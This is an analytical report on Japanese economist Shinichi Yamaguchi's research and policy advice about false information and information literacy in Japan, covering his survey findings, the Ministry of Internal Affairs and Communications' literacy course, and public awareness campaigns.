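# Shinichi Yamaguchi on information literacy as a defence against false information in Japan

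## Who Yamaguchi is and what he argues

Shinichi Yamaguchi (山口真一) is a Japanese economist who studies how false information spreads online and what reduces its harm. He works at the International University of Japan's Center for Global Communications (GLOCOM) and advises several Japanese ministries. He argues that people of every age should learn how information spreads and how to check it. He wants this education alongside fact-checking, duties for social media companies, and technology that detects fakes. Since 2023 he has closely linked this argument to generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound and video on request.

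### Career and posts

Yamaguchi received his doctorate in economics from Keio University in 2015, according to the English-language profile *YAMAGUCHI Shin'ichi*. His fields are econometrics (the statistical measurement of economic behaviour), social informatics and the economics of information. NII's *Yamaguchi Shinichi 山口 真一*, his entry in Japan's national database of research grants, lists work on the games industry, online reviews, "freemium" pricing, fake news and literacy education. In earlier work on who speaks online, he found that people with extreme views post more often, while the moderate majority keeps quiet for fear of attack.

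He was a lecturer at GLOCOM until 2019 and an associate professor from 2020. In July 2026, *山口 真一*, his author page on the business magazine Toyo Keizai's website (東洋経済オンライン), listed him as a professor. A dialogue from January 2026 and the grants database both list him as an associate professor, so the promotion probably came in the first half of 2026.

His seats on government panels matter because much of his argument first appeared as slides for them. He was one of eight outside members of the Cabinet Office's AI Strategy Council (AI戦略会議), according to its membership list, *AI 戦略会議 構成員名簿*. All eight also belong to the Cabinet Office's larger expert panel on AI strategy, the 人工知能戦略専門調査会. He has also advised the health and education ministries and the Fair Trade Commission. He speaks about false information most often to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications ("the Ministry"),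 which leads policy on the subject.

Most of his survey evidence comes from Innovation Nippon, a research project that GLOCOM runs with Google Japan. In the closing slide of Yamaguchi (2024), *偽・誤情報問題の現状と有効な対策* ("The false-information problem today and effective countermeasures"), he thanks Google Japan and two public science agencies for their support. Google owns YouTube, so it has a stake in how responsibility for dealing with false information is divided between users and platforms. In the same slides, he asks platforms for more transparency about their conduct in Japan and for ways to keep advertising money from sites that carry false information. The funding is still relevant to his calls for caution about legislation.

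### The basic terms

Disinformation is false information that someone makes or spreads with intent to deceive or harm. Misinformation is false information that people pass on in the mistaken belief that it is true. The Ministry makes the same distinction, and its definitions accompany Yamaguchi, Yamasaki and Morishita (2026), *How to Deal with Fake Information?*, a published conversation between Yamaguchi and two researchers from the Dentsu advertising group. Because the difference lies in intent, the same fabricated story can be disinformation when its author posts it and misinformation when someone who believes it forwards it. Surveys can seldom measure intent, so Yamaguchi mostly uses the Japanese compound 偽・誤情報, which covers both and is translated as "false information".

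Media and information literacy is the ability to find, interpret, check and responsibly pass on information, and to understand the media that carry it. Fact-checking is a narrower practice in which an organisation verifies a specific claim and publishes the result with its evidence. A deepfake is a realistic AI-made image, recording or video of something that did not happen. Yamaguchi (2023) notes in *偽・誤情報の現状とこれから求められる対策* ("False information today and the countermeasures now needed") that the word first meant a technique for swapping parts of two pictures or videos, then adopts this wider sense.

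### From deceived readers to changed elections

Yamaguchi's argument starts from how often people believe false information. In his 2024 survey, respondents accepted real-world false claims as correct in just over half of their answers, with no clear pattern by age. In March 2023 he had reported that people in their fifties and sixties were worse than younger people at recognising falsehoods, especially political ones. The two results differ on who is most at risk, but both are evidence against treating false information as a problem of the young, and a programme confined to schools would miss most of those affected.

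Yamaguchi argues that a person's mistaken belief about a news item can matter to others, citing an experiment from his 2022 book *ソーシャルメディア解体全書* ("Dismantling Social Media"). He showed participants two political falsehoods that had actually circulated and examined whether their support fell. A fair number of participants lowered their support, and those who had been weak supporters were the most easily swayed. He adds that weak supporters are also the most numerous. A falsehood can therefore influence the largest part of an electorate even if it doesn't sway committed supporters.

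Yamaguchi then claims that changing the minds of 5–10% of people is enough to produce an entirely different political situation. The arithmetic holds for close contests, since the margin moves by ten points if 5% of all voters switch from one candidate to the other. In a safe seat the same shift would not change the winner, and falsehoods aimed at rival candidates partly cancel out. Lower support also does not always change a vote, because a weak supporter may think less of a politician and still vote for the party. The experiment makes an effect on elections plausible, but it does not establish that false information decided any particular Japanese election, and Yamaguchi himself writes that it "can" influence results.

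His more recent evidence concerns how such claims reach voters. In the conversation with Dentsu's researchers, Yamaguchi cites an exit poll by NHK, the public broadcaster, from the 2024 election for governor of Hyogo. Voters consulted social media and video sites most, at 30%, while newspapers and television were at 24%. He stresses that the shift includes middle-aged and older voters, who used to watch online video mainly for entertainment. He also says that voters' main source of information markedly influenced their party vote in the 2025 upper-house election. Some of that association must come from people choosing sources that suit their politics.

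### Japan's preparedness

Yamaguchi thinks Japan is worse placed than comparable countries to deal with false information. He bases this on a survey he conducted with the Yomiuri Shimbun, a national newspaper, in Japan, the United States and South Korea. The survey tested whether people knew and understood terms about the digital information space, and asked how often they checked information. Japanese respondents tended to score low on the terms, and they were less likely than Americans and South Koreans to say they checked information at least "occasionally".

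Yamaguchi puts these results under the heading 日本の偽・誤情報耐性は低い, "Japan's resistance to false information is low". The results do not support so strong a claim. A person can explain what a filter bubble is (the narrowing of what someone sees online to what suits their past choices) and still believe a forged quotation. The data on checking are self-reported, and people in Japan, South Korea and the United States may well differ in how willing they are to claim a good habit. A better test would show equivalent false claims to people in all three countries and compare how many believed them. The survey does support the more modest claim that habits and vocabulary which might help are less common in Japan.

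Public familiarity with some of the vocabulary may be growing. In February 2025 Yamaguchi supervised a survey on the information environment by the think tank Dentsu Soken and the Japan Fact-Check Center. He said he was surprised how familiar the term "fact-checking" had become, and recalled that about 10–20% of people recognised it a few years earlier. The results on habits were less encouraging. Nearly 30% of respondents made no special effort to obtain reliable information, and about half found it difficult to verify whether news was correct.

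### "With Fake 2.0"

In September 2022, during floods in Shizuoka prefecture, a Twitter user posted AI-generated pictures as drone photographs of the disaster. To show how little skill this took, Yamaguchi typed three words, "Shizuoka disaster color", into an image generator and put the result in his slides for a Ministry panel. At a glance, the image looked like a real disaster photograph.

By November 2023 he was calling this new period the "With Fake 2.0 era". Yamaguchi (2023), in *Withフェイク2.0時代における偽・誤情報問題の未来と求められる対策* ("The future of the false-information problem in the With Fake 2.0 era, and the countermeasures needed"), describes it as a time when anyone can make a deepfake. He later explained the term as the second phase of living with fakes every day. He argues that the motives for spreading false information remain much the same, with some people seeking advertising revenue and others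 political advantage, but that more people can now act on them. Manipulating public opinion used to take an organisation with money, and he cites a business that had built some 40,000 fake online personas and used AI to write their posts.

A second effect is that once convincing fakes are common, people have reason to doubt genuine photographs too, and a quick check no longer settles whether one is real. In a small experiment, an Innovation Nippon survey asked participants to pick the most interesting of five news articles. When the researchers added that one of the five was fake, participants took 18 seconds longer to choose. Yamaguchi suggests that this constant suspicion helps to explain why people report stress about news, though he calls the idea "purely my hypothesis". The delay could also be a good sign, since literacy teachers want people to think longer about what they read.

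His forecasts about AI have run somewhat ahead of events. In November 2023 Yamaguchi expected that within one or two years people would be unable to verify text, images and video by eye. In January 2026, after that period had ended, he still said this would happen "soon". He also expected false information to grow explosively, but a year later he told the Ministry that AI-made images and videos were still a limited share of the total, though he repeated that an explosion was possible. The delay may help his argument for information literacy, because ordinary checking is still useful if most false information is of the ordinary kind.

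### Why literacy, and what stands beside it

Yamaguchi concludes from these steps that people of all ages should be taught information literacy. In March 2023 he compared it to Japanese and mathematics, as a subject everyone needs, because everyone now publishes information as well as reading it. Yamaguchi (2025) calls this an "era of universal media" in *Opening the Future of the Information Society*, an essay for Keio University. The comparison with school subjects also implies an economic argument. A person who learns to check information before sharing it protects those who would have received a false message, so society gains more than the learner does and has a reason to pay for the teaching.

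Education can also reach false information that other measures cannot. Yamaguchi reports that false information in his research spread most often through conversation with family and friends, where platforms cannot attach warning labels.

Even so, he has never presented literacy as sufficient. In each of his three presentations to Ministry panels between March 2023 and November 2024, he says that false information has no cure-all (特効薬), that nobody can eradicate it, and that improvement depends on cooperation among platforms, media, educators and researchers. He thinks platforms should change which content spreads and which content earns money, and that detection technology should handle fakes that people cannot recognise. He wants legal regulation kept to a minimum because governments can use laws on false information against their critics.

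Fact-checking gives information-literate readers accurate information to find when they check a claim. Yamaguchi's example is a March 2021 rumour that Prime Minister Yoshihide Suga's vaccine injection was faked. He reports that 95% of the tweets he counted on the day of the news endorsed the rumour, and that after fact-checkers published, 99.79% were spreading the correction. These are shares of tweets, so the shift may only mean that believers stopped posting. But someone who searched for the story afterwards would have found mostly the correction, and Yamaguchi expects fact-checking to benefit mainly people with moderate opinions who are looking for information.

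### How the emphasis has moved

Yamaguchi calls for literacy education throughout his statements from 2023 onwards, but he has become more explicit about its limits. In March 2023 he already wanted deepfake detectors that anyone could use. Two months later, in a paper for the AI Strategy Council, he called generative AI a tool to adopt while "fearing it correctly" (Yamaguchi, 2023, *議論用資料*, "Material for discussion"). The clearest change came in slides from that November, where he wrote that the problem of false information would exceed what human literacy can handle and that technology therefore had to address it. In the same slides he still called literacy education supremely necessary for society as a whole.

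A year later, Yamaguchi seems to have shifted his emphasis back towards education. In November 2024 he gave it three slides, compared with one in each of his 2023 presentations to the Ministry, and technology no longer had its own slide. This was probably mostly because he was addressing a panel on improving literacy. But he was a little less enthusiastic about education than before, now calling it "a plus" for society and adding a warning that people who rate their own critical thinking highly are easier to deceive.

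In January 2026 Yamaguchi discussed literacy by comparing the information society with industrialisation. Industrial growth brought pollution and labour abuses, and societies needed institutions, education and technology together to reduce them. He expects the information society to need the same three. On deepfakes, he said there would be "no choice but to counter technology with technology", with tools that people can use without having to think about them. He also mentioned research in which people who searched more were sometimes more likely to fall for a falsehood, which complicates teaching people to look things up.

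Institutions became more prominent in Yamaguchi's work that summer. In June he published *嘘で満ちていく社会* (2026) ("A society filling with lies"), a book for general readers. In July Toyo Keizai ran Yamaguchi (2026), *｢外国勢力による関与の痕跡｣｢選挙介入も｣情報操作が容易な令和､専門家が進言する｢制度的対策｣の中身*, an article on foreign interference in elections whose headline mentions "institutional measures" (制度的対策). The article is weak evidence of a turn away from education, because editors often write headlines and his January formula already included institutions. But it fits with his statements since November 2023, which increasingly ask less of the individual reader when the opponent is a state or a machine.

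## What the national surveys found about literacy

Yamaguchi's case for literacy education draws on surveys in which he and his colleagues showed people false claims that had circulated in Japan. For an Innovation Nippon report of April 2022, he and Tsukasa Tanihara, a visiting researcher at GLOCOM, used 12 such claims about COVID-19 vaccines and politics. Yamaguchi told the Ministry in 2023 that 40.4% of respondents had come across at least one of them. On average, 43.4% of those who had seen a vaccine claim realised it was false, compared with only 20.3% for a political claim. He attributes the difference to the mass media, which had worked hard to publish correct information about vaccines.

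The report became the basis of a journal article, *Relationship between misinformation spreading behaviour and true/false judgments and literacy*, in which Yamaguchi and Tanihara (2023) tested two hypotheses. The first was that people who believe a false claim are more likely to spread it than people who do not. The second was that people with lower media and information literacy are more likely to spread false claims.

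They used a logit model, a standard way of relating a yes-or-no outcome to several factors at once. Here the outcome is whether a person passed on a particular claim. If p is the probability that they did, the model has this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β₁ × judgement + β₂ × literacy + β₃ × media use + β₄ × politics + β₅ × personal characteristics + γ × claim

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. Someone with a 20% chance of sharing has odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or one to four. Using log odds keeps the predicted probability between 0 and 1, whatever the values on the right. Each β is the change in log odds associated with a one-step change in its factor while the others stay the same. The last term accounts for some claims spreading more easily than others. Researchers usually convert the results into percentage points, which are easier to read.

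The data supported both hypotheses, for conversation as well as social media. People who believed a vaccine falsehood were 20.7 percentage points more likely to pass it on than people who had recognised it as false. The difference between those with the highest and lowest media literacy was 27.1 points. In the same 2023 slides, Yamaguchi said research had shown that literacy strongly affects both how people judge false information and whether they spread it. His next large survey supported only the effect on spreading.

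### The February 2024 survey

Yamaguchi, Watanabe and colleagues (2024), in *Innovation Nippon 2024 偽・誤情報、ファクトチェック、教育啓発に関する調査研究* ("A study of false information, fact-checking and education"), screened 20,000 members of an internet panel aged 15 to 69, matched to the population by age and sex. They then questioned 5,000 of these people in detail. The survey covered 15 false claims from 2022 and 2023 about politics, health, war and diversity. One claim was that the Kishida government would tax scholarships and unemployment benefit, and another was that saunas kill 17,000 people a year. In the screening sample, 37% had seen or heard at least one of the claims. The main sample deliberately included a larger share of such people, and the researchers weighted the answers to correct for this.

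People who encountered one of these false claims believed it about 51% of the time, recognised it as false about 14% of the time, and otherwise could not say whether it was true. They passed the claim on about 17% of the time. About half of these cases of sharing involved telling family, friends or acquaintances in conversation, and reposting on social media came second, at 27%. The researchers also counted a "like" as sharing, because X (formerly Twitter) could show liked posts to other users. According to GLOCOM's summary edition of the study (2024), the share of people who recognise false claims has hardly changed since its 2019 survey.

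The researchers measured literacy in four ways. For information literacy, respondents answered questions about short texts, such as which of four sentences about a restaurant contains no opinion (the one saying it opened in 2005). For media literacy, they agreed or disagreed with nine statements, such as "net news carries neutral and objective articles". They were scored on critical thinking using 20 inference problems adapted from a long-established American test. They also rated their own critical thinking on 27 items.

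The table gives the change in probability, in percentage points, associated with one extra point on each measure in the survey by Yamaguchi and colleagues.

| Measure | Scale | Recognising a claim as false | Passing a claim on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media literacy score | 1–4 | no significant difference | −8.6 |
| Information literacy score | 0–5 | no significant difference | −2.3 |
| Critical-thinking score | 0–20 | no significant difference | −0.4 |
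| Self-rated critical thinking | 1–7 | −1.1 | +1.3 |

### Less sharing without better judgement

People with higher literacy scores shared less false information, but they were no better at recognising it. The sharing model controls for what each person thought of the claim, so among people who believed a falsehood, the more literate were less likely to repeat it. This kind of literacy seems to affect what people do with a claim, whether or not they have made up their minds about it. If so, teaching it could reduce the spread of false information even if pupils remained just as easy to fool.

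Yamaguchi and colleagues rightly warn that a non-significant result does not prove there is no effect. But the estimates for judgement are close to zero, and the one for the critical-thinking score was nearly significant in the opposite direction to the one expected. The tests may partly explain this, because the average critical-thinking score was only 6.3 out of 20, and a test on which most people do badly does not distinguish well between them. A simpler explanation is that readers who can separate fact from opinion in a sentence still can't tell whether the government plans to tax scholarships unless they already know or look it up.

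The link between media literacy and sharing appears fairly consistent. In the 2024 survey, the likelihood of sharing differed by about 25 percentage points between the highest and lowest possible literacy scores, close to the 27 points in the earlier study, which used different claims. Few people score at either extreme, however, and a half-point difference in score corresponds to a difference of about four percentage points in sharing. The link between belief and sharing was less consistent. People who believed a claim were only 5.3 percentage points more likely to share it than people who recognised it as false, compared with 20.7 points for the earlier vaccine claims. People who had not decided whether a claim was true were the least likely to share it.

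Because all 15 claims were false, the survey can't show whether people who didn't share them had good judgement or were reluctant to share any news. If literacy lessons also made people less willing to share accurate flood warnings, part of the lessons' benefit would be lost. Sharing is also self-reported, and respondents who know that spreading rumours is bad may forget having done it or prefer not to say.

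### The people who rate themselves highly

People who rated their own critical thinking more highly were worse at recognising false information and more likely to share it. The model holds test scores constant, so in effect it compares people who did equally well on the tests but rated themselves differently, which makes "overconfidence" a fair description. From the bottom of the self-rating scale to the top, the chance of recognising a falsehood fell by roughly 7 percentage points and the chance of sharing it rose by roughly 8. The 7-point drop is large given that people recognised only 14.5% of the false claims they met.

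Members of the project's expert panel suggested that a habit of doubting information can lead people into conspiracy theories. Someone proud of seeing through official accounts may readily believe a claim that the authorities are hiding something. But part of the result could come from the questionnaire, because some respondents tend to choose the favourable or agreeable answer whatever the question. They would claim ability on all 27 items and also call the false claims correct. The media literacy statements are less open to this problem, because agreement earns the higher mark on some and disagreement on others.

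Yamaguchi had similarly reported in his 2022 book that people who rated their own media literacy highly were more likely to spread false information. GLOCOM recommends that educators design their teaching so that people do not finish it believing they are now good critical thinkers.

### Which checking habits went with noticing

Yamaguchi and colleagues also asked how people usually check whether something is true. People who follow links and look for the original source were 4.9 points more likely to recognise a false claim, and people who run image searches were 2.7 points more likely. Those who read other people's reactions on social media or in comment sections were 2.8 points less likely. They may think they are collecting a range of views when the platform is showing them mostly a single view.

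The most common ways of checking information were looking at who had published it (43.7%) and searching for related keywords (39.3%), but neither was associated with better recognition of false information. The more useful habits were rarer, with only 9.3% following links to the source and 6.7% searching for images. Advice to "look it up" is therefore probably too vague, and lessons would do better to teach people how to trace a claim to its origin.

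These results are about general habits. The survey did not ask whether respondents had traced the source of a specific claim, such as the one about saunas. The image-search result is only just statistically significant. The analysis allowed for correlation between answers about the same claim, but with just 15 claims that method tends to overstate certainty. I would put more weight on the result for following links, which is larger and clearer.

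People who had visited a fact-checking site were 5.4 points more likely to recognise a false claim, but also 12.3 points more likely to pass it on. The researchers suggest that some of them were sharing the claim to warn others. This is plausible, since the survey counted passing on a claim as sharing even when the person said it was false. People who had recognised a claim as false also shared it more than those who were undecided. Of those who had shared a claim without realising it was false, 13.2% said they had done so to find out whether it was true. The number of shares is therefore only a rough measure of harm, and future surveys should ask what people said when they passed the claim on.

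### Literacy and the effect of a correction

Literacy may also help people when they read a correction. In *Literacy is necessary to understand Fact-Checking*, Tanihara and Yamaguchi (2023) asked people to judge real-world false claims before and after seeing a fact-check. Information literacy mattered for whether people ended up with an accurate view. Many still called the claim true after seeing the fact-check. Tanihara and Yamaguchi warn that spreading fact-checks indiscriminately on social media could backfire with readers who lack the literacy to follow them.

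The 2024 survey included a similar experiment. The researchers took respondents who had failed to reject the claim that COVID-19 vaccination causes miscarriage and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups read a fact-check, from the health ministry, BuzzFeed Japan or the Yomiuri Shimbun, and the fourth read nothing. When asked again, 49.7%, 53.9% and 58.8% of the three groups that read a fact-check judged the claim false, compared with 5.8% of the fourth.

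A difference that large is good evidence that fact-checks can change minds, at least immediately and among people who read them properly. The analysis included only people who passed a quiz on the article, and in real life many readers would not read closely enough to pass. The ranking of the three publishers is much less certain. The report describes every difference between them as significant at the 0.1% level, but no more than about 3,000 people can have taken part, and with so few people, gaps of four or five points could easily be due to chance.

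### Do lessons cause checking?

Only 8.8% of people who had learned about the nature of online information, whether at school, at work or on their own, said they never check whether information is correct, compared with 32.1% of those who had never learned about it.

Age accounts for some of this gap. More than 60% of teenagers had received such teaching, compared with under 20% of people over 50, and younger people also check more. Suppose, for illustration, that lessons have no effect, and that 10% of people under 30 and 35% of older people never check. If the under-30s made up 40% of those with lessons and 15% of those without, the two groups would still differ by about six points. The actual gap is 23 points, so age probably explains only part of it.

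Prior interest is harder to rule out as an explanation. People most often learned through web pages and videos, which they mostly choose for themselves, and those curious enough to watch a video on verification probably checked things already. People also learn from lessons which answer to a survey question is the right one.

The results for young people are another reason for caution. People in their teens and twenties had received the most teaching, yet they shared the most false claims (20.8% and 24.2%, against 17.3% overall), and their judgement was about the same as everyone else's. Heavy use of social media may explain the sharing, and they might have done worse without the lessons. The survey can't show whether the lessons helped. That would take tests before and after a lesson, preferably with a randomly chosen comparison group.

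### The Ministry's and Dentsu Soken's surveys

In spring 2025, the Ministry surveyed 2,820 people. *Publication of the Results of Survey on ICT Literacy* (2025) reports that 47.7% of those who had encountered false information thought it was true or probably true, and 25.5% had spread it. A year later, the Ministry surveyed 5,640 people, with advice from Yamaguchi and Fujio Toriumi of the University of Tokyo. The corresponding figures in *Publication of the Results of Survey on ICT Literacy* (2026) were 48.4% and 20.3%.

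The Ministry had changed both the sample and the content of the survey, so the fall in sharing isn't evidence of progress. The figure for belief is more informative, because three surveys in three years, using different questionnaires, all found that people believe about half of the false claims they come across.

The full Japanese results, the Ministry's *ICTリテラシー実態調査* (2026) ("Survey on ICT literacy"), are more useful for assessing judgement because respondents assessed eight true items as well as seven false ones. They also took a five-question literacy test, and 39.5% got every question wrong. That share was 19.9% among people who judged at least 60% of the items accurately and 53.5% among those who judged fewer than 20% accurately. Higher literacy was therefore associated with better judgement, contrary to the 2024 result.

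I doubt that this overturns the earlier finding. The 2024 model adjusted for age, education and interest in news, but the Ministry compared groups directly, without these adjustments. A third of its respondents judged fewer than 20% of the items accurately, which is worse than most people would do by guessing, so many of them must have repeatedly answered "can't say". Respondents who hurry through a questionnaire would do badly on both the news items and the test, and this alone would make the two scores appear related.

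People who had spread false information also did worse on the literacy test. Of this group, 48.9% got every question wrong, compared with 24.7% of those who had come across false information but not spread it. This agrees with both of Yamaguchi's earlier studies. However, the test overlaps slightly with the behaviour, because one question covers whether people should immediately spread information that concerns human life. Someone who thinks they should loses a mark and is also more likely to share.

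The Ministry's data also support the findings on source-checking and overconfidence. Among people who stopped to think about a false claim, 44.9% of those who then decided not to share it had checked its source, compared with 27.7% of those who shared it. The difference was much smaller for searching the web (54.2% against 48.0%). Of those who were sure they could spot a deepfake, 61.5% failed every question on the literacy test, a far higher share than in any other group. People who thought they might be fooled by false information tended to judge the news items more accurately.

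Dentsu Soken's surveys measure awareness and habits, so they provide less evidence on whether literacy protects people. The share of people who made no special effort to get reliable information in February 2025 was almost the same as the 30.7% in the Innovation Nippon survey a year earlier. Yamaguchi was surprised by how familiar the term "fact-checking" was, but about 48% of people in that earlier survey had already heard of it. Dentsu Soken (2026) and the Japan Fact-Check Center published a further *Information Integrity Survey* in April 2026, again under Yamaguchi's supervision.

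## The government course and the public campaigns

The Ministry offers a free course on false information called *インターネットとの向き合い方* ("How to deal with the internet"). In fiscal 2021 it hired the consultancy Mizuho Research & Technologies to study literacy teaching abroad and produce material suited to Japan. Yamaguchi chaired the panel of seven specialists who advised on the work, and GLOCOM developed and tested the course. The Ministry published the course in June 2022 with a report by Mizuho Research & Technologies (2022), *メディア情報リテラシー向上施策の現状と課題等に関する調査結果報告* ("Survey report on measures to improve media and information literacy"). GLOCOM wrote the report's two chapters on the course.

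Jun Sakamoto, an education scholar at Hosei University who also sat on the panel, writes in *Cultural Background and Government Policy on Disinformation and Conspiracy Theories in Japan* (2024) that GLOCOM's April 2022 survey report had a major influence on the Ministry's policy. The panel had first met in December 2021, so the report came too late to explain the decision to make a course.

### What the lesson teaches

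GLOCOM based the course on two European Union programmes, "Get Your Facts Straight!" and the shorter "Spot and Fight Disinformation", but used examples familiar in Japan instead. It kept the lecture under an hour because long programmes spread slowly and many participants abroad had dropped out of them. The slides come with a word-for-word script that a teacher or librarian with no special training can read aloud, and instructors may edit both the slides and the script.

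The course has ten learning goals. Learners should understand:

- what false information is like, and what forms misleading information takes
- why they can be deceived themselves, and why people set out to deceive them
- how believing or sharing falsehoods affects them and society
- how algorithms influence what they see online
- which sources are reliable, how to check information and how to handle it
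- how fact differs from opinion, and why opinions vary

The lecture has five parts. The first defines disinformation and misinformation. In the second, the lecturer explains why people are easily deceived, starting with the example of two identical microwave ovens at the same price. Most people prefer the one whose label also shows a higher "original" price. The lecturer argues from this that people believe what they want to believe. The third part covers consequences, including the case of a woman whom social media users wrongly linked to a 2019 road-rage incident. She traced the people who had posted and shared the claim, and courts awarded her damages.

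The fourth part is a checklist that starts with four basic questions: is there a source, is the person an expert in that field, what are others saying, and is the image genuine? Four more follow: do you believe it only because you know the person who told you, have you questioned the charts, does someone have a motive, and what do fact-checkers say?

The last part covers fact and opinion. It ends with a drawing of people looking at the same figure from different sides, one seeing a 6 and another a 9. The lecturer asks learners to remember the drawing if an argument breaks out over who is right and what is false. This is good advice for disagreements about values, but it fits badly in a course on false information, where one side is often wrong.

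### The checklist applied to a false post

One of the course's examples is a message that spread through messaging apps in April 2020. It claimed that anyone who could hold a deep breath for ten seconds did not have COVID-19. A friend might forward it and say it comes from a nurse in Tokyo.

The message doesn't name the nurse or include a link, so the learner can't trace the source or confirm her expertise. A prefectural police force had also posted the claim from its official account, which made it look more trustworthy, but the police are not medical experts. Searching for what others are saying leads to the World Health Organization's page of COVID-19 myths, which lists the claim as false. There is no image or chart to examine. The friendship is a reason for extra care, because people readily believe those they talk to most. Asking about motive helps little, since most people who forwarded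 the message probably meant well.

Only the search shows that the claim is false. The other questions give reasons to doubt it, and before anyone has published a correction, doubt may be all the checklist can provide. The course's rule for that situation is not to pass a claim on if you can't tell whether it is true. This fits Yamaguchi's 2024 survey, which linked literacy to less sharing but not to better judgement.

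### The second edition

GLOCOM revised the course in February 2025. Yamaguchi and Ken Ogiso, a visiting researcher at GLOCOM, had supervised the first edition, and Daisuke Furuta of the company MediaCollab joined them for the second. According to the new overview, they wanted to include recent cases, research findings and the effects of generative AI. They also lowered the starting level from high school to junior high school.

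The first edition's script treated deepfakes largely as a future danger that might let someone invent a politician's speech or fabricate evidence for a trial. The second edition's slides describe real incidents. In one, criminals used AI to create a fake company president who appeared in an online meeting and ordered a payment, and the company nearly lost the money. In another, someone in Japan posted AI-generated disaster footage that other users believed and shared. The slides warn that sharing such footage can endanger people who need rescue and may make the person sharing it legally liable.

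The checklist also changed, not entirely for the better. Under "is the image genuine?", the first edition included advice to run an image search for the same picture elsewhere. The second edition replaces this with the question of whether generative AI made the picture. The change is understandable because an image search can't match a newly generated fake, but learners may be unable to answer the new question, and they have lost a method they could use. Image searching was also one of the few habits associated with better recognition in Yamaguchi's 2024 survey. The new slides also omit the earlier advice to ask who funds a fact-checking organisation and whether it has political leanings.

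The main message of both editions is a warning against overconfidence. The lecturer opens with an incomplete sentence about who is easily deceived and completes it at the end. In the second edition, the answer is people who are confident that "I won't be deceived". Yamaguchi's 2024 survey supports this warning, and he had already cited similar American research to teachers in November 2023. He said that about 90% of people in that research thought they were better than average at judging whether information was true, and about 75% overestimated their ability.

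The slides include a new statistic that 85% of people do not notice false information. This figure comes from the 2024 survey and includes people who could not say whether a claim was true, so a lecturer who presents it as the share of people deceived would be exaggerating.

### What the pilot measured

GLOCOM tested the first edition on Zoom in February 2022 with 25 students and 22 other adults, recruited through an online research company. Ogiso gave the lecture. Participants took the same ten-question test immediately before and after it, and had to select all the correct statements in each question.

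The average score rose by 1.41 points, from 7.21 to about 8.6 out of 10. Students gained 1.52 points and the other adults 1.27. The students' gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The result for the other adults is weaker, because a difference that large would occur about 7% of the time even if the lecture had no effect. GLOCOM called the other adults' gain significant by using a looser threshold than the customary 5%.

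People who started with seven points or fewer gained 2.34 points on average, and GLOCOM concluded that the course helps people with low literacy most. That may be true, but some of this pattern would appear even if it weren't, because some people score badly the first time through bad luck and do better on a second attempt, and anyone who starts with ten points cannot improve.

The pilot had no control group, and GLOCOM reported no later follow-up. It shows that people could recall the lecture's main points immediately afterwards. Scores on reliable sources hardly moved, because many participants still did not select the statement that the health ministry's website is more reliable on infectious diseases than family and friends. GLOCOM noted that the slides had not covered this and suggested adding it. The test in the second edition's teaching manual replaces that statement with one about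 experts, so scores from the two editions are not directly comparable.

The test also contains no news items to judge. GLOCOM considered having people fact-check real claims before and after the lecture, which would have measured the skill itself, but decided this was too burdensome for a course it wanted others to adopt. That is a fair reason to leave the exercise out of ordinary classes, though a pilot with 47 people could have included it.

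GLOCOM also did not measure whether the lecture made people less confident, though one panel member had called breaking participants' confidence very important. Afterwards, 98% agreed at least somewhat that they could now be alert to possible falsehoods. GLOCOM took this as a good result, but it could also mean that some people left feeling safer than they should.

### What controlled trials have found

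Trials elsewhere have used comparison groups and asked people to judge actual claims. *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news in the United States and India* (Guess, Lerner, Lyons and colleagues, 2020) tested short tips modelled on a Facebook campaign. Americans who read the tips became 26.5% better at telling mainstream headlines from false ones, and some of the gain remained several weeks later. Highly educated Indians improved by 17.5%, but the gain did not last. In a largely rural part of northern India, the tips had no detectable effect.

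The tips also made people trust mainstream headlines less, although the drop was smaller than for false ones. GLOCOM's test would not detect this loss of trust. Someone who left the lecture distrusting all news could still score well, because most of the correct answers are the cautious ones.

The best evidence for sustained teaching comes from *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan, Chauchard and colleagues, 2025), which reports a trial with about 13,500 pupils in 583 villages in Bihar, India. Pupils who took a four-month classroom course became better at telling true information from false, and they were still better at it four months after the course ended. The lessons were about health, but the pupils also got better at judging political claims, and their parents improved too.

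These results make it plausible that literacy teaching works in Japan, but the Bihar course was much longer than a one-hour lecture. A Japanese trial could randomly assign schools to take the course now or next year, and test both groups on true and false news after several months.

### Yamaguchi's advice on teaching

In November 2024 Yamaguchi advised the Ministry to start from the assumption that everyone can be deceived and to teach a few essential points. He recommended four kinds of content:

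- **Checklists** for verifying information, especially by searching for images and following links to the original source.
- **Prebunking**, which means warning people about likely falsehoods before they meet them, for example by explaining which rumours usually follow a disaster.
- **How the information environment works**, with more attention to what happens than to terms such as "filter bubble".
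- **Not becoming a spreader**, by being careful when a post is exciting or upsetting, and checking at least the things one wants to share.

The last of these, checking information before sharing it, is probably the most realistic. Few people will investigate everything they read, but most share only a small part of it, so checking just that part takes much less effort and still protects other people.

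Yamaguchi also says that courses offer depth and that recorded versions can serve large audiences. Short videos cover only the main points but reach people who would never sign up for a lecture. The second edition goes into more depth than the first, with a 120-minute format that includes half an hour of group discussion.

### The YouTube campaign

Yamaguchi points to a YouTube campaign, which the Ministry and GLOCOM helped supervise, as a way to reach many people. Its slogan, "#ほんとかな？が、あなたを守る", means roughly "Asking 'is that true?' protects you". YouTube (2024) announced the second year's videos, by seven creators and celebrities including the veteran television presenter Tetsuko Kuroyanagi. Their three messages were that false information is part of everyday life, that fact-checking matters, and that careless sharing can harm others.

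All three messages are about what users should do, which suits Google as YouTube's owner. After a GLOCOM event in May 2023, held with Google's cooperation and the support of several ministries, YouTube (2023) also described how the company itself gives prominence to reliable sources on news and health. But people who watch the campaign's videos hear mainly about their own responsibilities.

Research suggests that similar videos have a small effect. The University of Cambridge's *Social media experiment reveals potential to 'inoculate' millions of users against misinformation* (2022) describes 90-second clips about manipulation techniques such as scapegoating. Psychologists made the clips with a Google unit and placed them in YouTube's advertising slots. The researchers' own article, PTI's *YouTube* (2022), reports that five million people saw the videos as advertisements and one million watched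 them. Viewers questioned within a day were about 5% better on average at recognising a manipulation technique. This is useful for something so cheap, but the experiment did not measure whether viewers later believed or shared fewer falsehoods. The Japanese videos give more general advice, so their effect could be even smaller.

### Digital Positive Action

The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications started its own campaign, Digital Positive Action, in January 2025. That May it added television and web commercials about false information, fake videos, fraudulent advertising and online abuse. It named no outside advisers when it announced the commercials, so the announcement does not show whether Yamaguchi had a role. He advised on the Ministry's literacy survey a year later.

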